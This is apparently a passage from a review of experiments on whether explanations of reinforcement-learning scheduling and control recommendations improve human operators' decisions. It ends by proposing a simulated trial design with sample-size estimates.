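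*Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'* (van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024) describes the experiment closest to learned scheduling, which used a Dutch supply-chain game. In each of ten rounds, the player orders parts or finished products, assembles phones and game computers, and ships phones between two countries before knowing the demand. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can recommend a complete plan for the round. The 150 participants each played three games and earned money according to their scores. One group never saw the policy's plans, one saw them only in the second game, one only in the third, and one in both.

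Players applied the plan unchanged about half the time, and larger changes were associated with lower scores. Players with a more positive attitude towards AI changed the plan less. Attitude is a poor basis for deciding whether to rely on a particular plan, because it has no bearing on whether that plan is good.

The plan improved scores only for less experienced players, and even that result is uncertain. Two groups first saw the plan in the second game, under identical conditions, but only one scored significantly higher than the group without it. In the third game, players with and without the plan did about equally well. The players received little information about the policy, and van Jaarsveld and colleagues leave the effect of explaining it to future research. The players also had no private information, which people in a factory may have, so some of the changes that lowered scores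 in the game might have been improvements in a factory.

### A control room and a press line

Two studies come closer to operators' work, but neither separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 chemical engineering students in a simulated control room for formaldehyde production. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a tank fails and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.

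All the students could look up written procedures on the screen. One group also had a panel that named the likely root cause, listed the steps to take and gave the exact value to set, as calculated by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. This group reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner, followed the operating guidelines more accurately and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were nearly the same in both groups.

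The group with the panel also had lower situational awareness, meaning they understood less about what was happening in the plant and what would happen next. The paper's abstract mentions an increase, but the detailed comparison shows a decrease. Eye tracking showed that these students looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. An operator who follows suggestions without watching the process will do well until a suggestion is wrong, and the experiment didn't include deliberately wrong suggestions.

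The comparison group was not given the root cause, the steps or the exact value, so the benefit could come from any one of these or a combination. Students who found the AI easier to understand also tended to have better situational awareness. This is only a correlation, and a better grasp of the process may have made the suggestions easier to understand. Students who trusted the AI more also tended to react faster, but they did not always follow its suggestions. One student who ignored the suggestions and failed gave the AI a higher trust score than a student who followed them and recovered quickly.

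*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared two screens for maintenance decisions on an automotive press line. The first showed warnings and error codes. The second added causes, information about confidence and recommended corrective actions. Three experienced operators worked through four simulated faults with each screen. Apak reports steadier trust and better situational awareness with the second screen.

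This is too little evidence to base a decision on. The operators may have done better because the second screen showed them what to do, not because it explained why. They also worked on the same faults with both screens, so whichever screen they used later had an advantage. With three operators, Apak could only describe the results and rightly warns against generalising from them. The study is most useful as a pilot, since it shows that researchers can run such a comparison with real operators and press data.

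No trial yet seems to have given plant staff the same advice from a learned scheduler or controller, with and without an explanation, and then measured their decisions.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Identical advice in both groups? | Could people check the advice? | Result of adding an explanation or using a readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, circuit boards | yes | yes, by looking at the board | better decisions |
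| Haubitz and colleagues, forecasts | yes | no | worse decisions for the simple method, no clear change for the complex one |
| DeStefano and colleagues, store stock | no, two different models | only the method | more overrides and worse results |
| Abbas and colleagues, control room | no, only one group had advice | partly, against the procedures | faster recovery, similar consequences |
| Apak, press line | no, one screen added recommended actions | partly, against the operators' experience | steadier trust, but only three operators |

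Ease of verification is the most plausible reason for the contrast between the two experiments with identical advice, and it fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if people can use it to check the answer. But this account is not established, because the experiments also differ in the task, the participants and the quality of the advice, and nobody has varied ease of verification alone with a learned scheduler.

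The purpose of an explanation depends on whether the planner has information that the policy lacks. If the planner has none, and the policy makes better decisions than the planner, the best result comes from accepting every decision, so an explanation can help only by preventing overrides. If the planner knows about the 11:15 truck, the explanation should show that the policy didn't take it into account. A list of the inputs the policy used might do this better than a full account of its reasoning, because the planner can quickly see that the truck isn't on it.

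Explanations can also make planners overconfident about overriding a decision. A planner who reads that the policy avoided a changeover may think of a reason why the changeover doesn't matter today, and feel more certain than the reason justifies. The allocators at Tapestry seem to have done this. An explanation that shows how much worse the alternative would be, such as 40 more machine minutes, gives the planner something to test the reason against, while a description of the method makes it easier to rationalize.

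Time pressure probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it. The Siemens workers had about ten seconds per board and used five. Five seconds is enough to glance at a highlighted spot but not to compare two timetables. A planner who has no time to check an explanation can only accept the advice or fall back on habit, and a neat chart may then make the advice more convincing without helping the planner judge it.

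Medicine has many more such studies, but they are also inconclusive. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 87 studies that compared people working alone with people working with AI, and 76 of them reported positive results. But explanations and displays of uncertainty, a prominent theme in 53 studies, had both good and bad effects. AI advice can therefore improve decisions overall even when the explanations attached to it add nothing.

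### A trial that would settle the question

The trial should give working planners the same recommendations from one learned scheduler and vary only what appears beside them. Each planner would work through five sets of 40 decisions in a simulated shop. In one set, the planner would decide without advice. In the others, the recommendation would appear alone, with a path through a decision tree, with a list of influential inputs, or with a what-if comparison. The order of the sets and the cases in them would vary between planners.

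The mix of cases matters as much as the displays. The recommendation should be right in 32 of the 40 cases, but in 16 of those it should look wrong to an experienced planner, such as "B first" when job A is due earlier. These 16 cases show whether an explanation keeps planners from overriding correct recommendations. In the remaining eight cases, the recommendation should be wrong. Four of these errors would come from faults in the policy, such as a poor choice after a breakdown. In the other four cases, the planner would receive a fact that the policy lacks, such as a note about the 11:15 truck.

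To score the decisions, the researchers would need a more accurate simulator than the one behind the what-if display, with the real changeover times and the facts that only the planner knows. If the same simulator produced both the display and the scores, the what-if comparison would always count as correct, and the trial could not detect the harm the comparison does when the simulator is wrong.

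The main measure should be the cost of each decision compared with the best available choice, because this counts an idle bottleneck more heavily than a short delay. The researchers should also report the two parts of appropriate reliance separately, along with the results of the policy alone and the planners alone. To test the effect of time pressure, they would give planners one minute per decision for half the cases and three minutes for the rest. The 200 decisions would then take under seven hours, which could be spread over several days.

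If planners override 50% of wrong recommendations without an explanation and 65% with one, the trial needs about 170 independent decisions on wrong recommendations for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each planner supplies eight, so if the correlation between one planner's decisions is 0.1, the trial needs about 36 planners. It would need about 55 to measure the effect separately for recommendations that are wrong because the policy is faulty and those that are wrong because it lacks relevant facts.

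A test in a live plant would take much longer. The plant could show explanations on randomly chosen shifts and compare the cost of lateness and machine time with the other shifts, but costs also vary from shift to shift for many other reasons. If their standard deviation is 20% of the average and explanations cut the average cost by 3%, the plant needs about 700 shifts with explanations and 700 without, or about 15 months at three shifts a day. The policy would also have to stay the same throughout, which few shops with changing products could manage. It therefore makes sense to run the simulated trial first and take only the best display to the shop floor.
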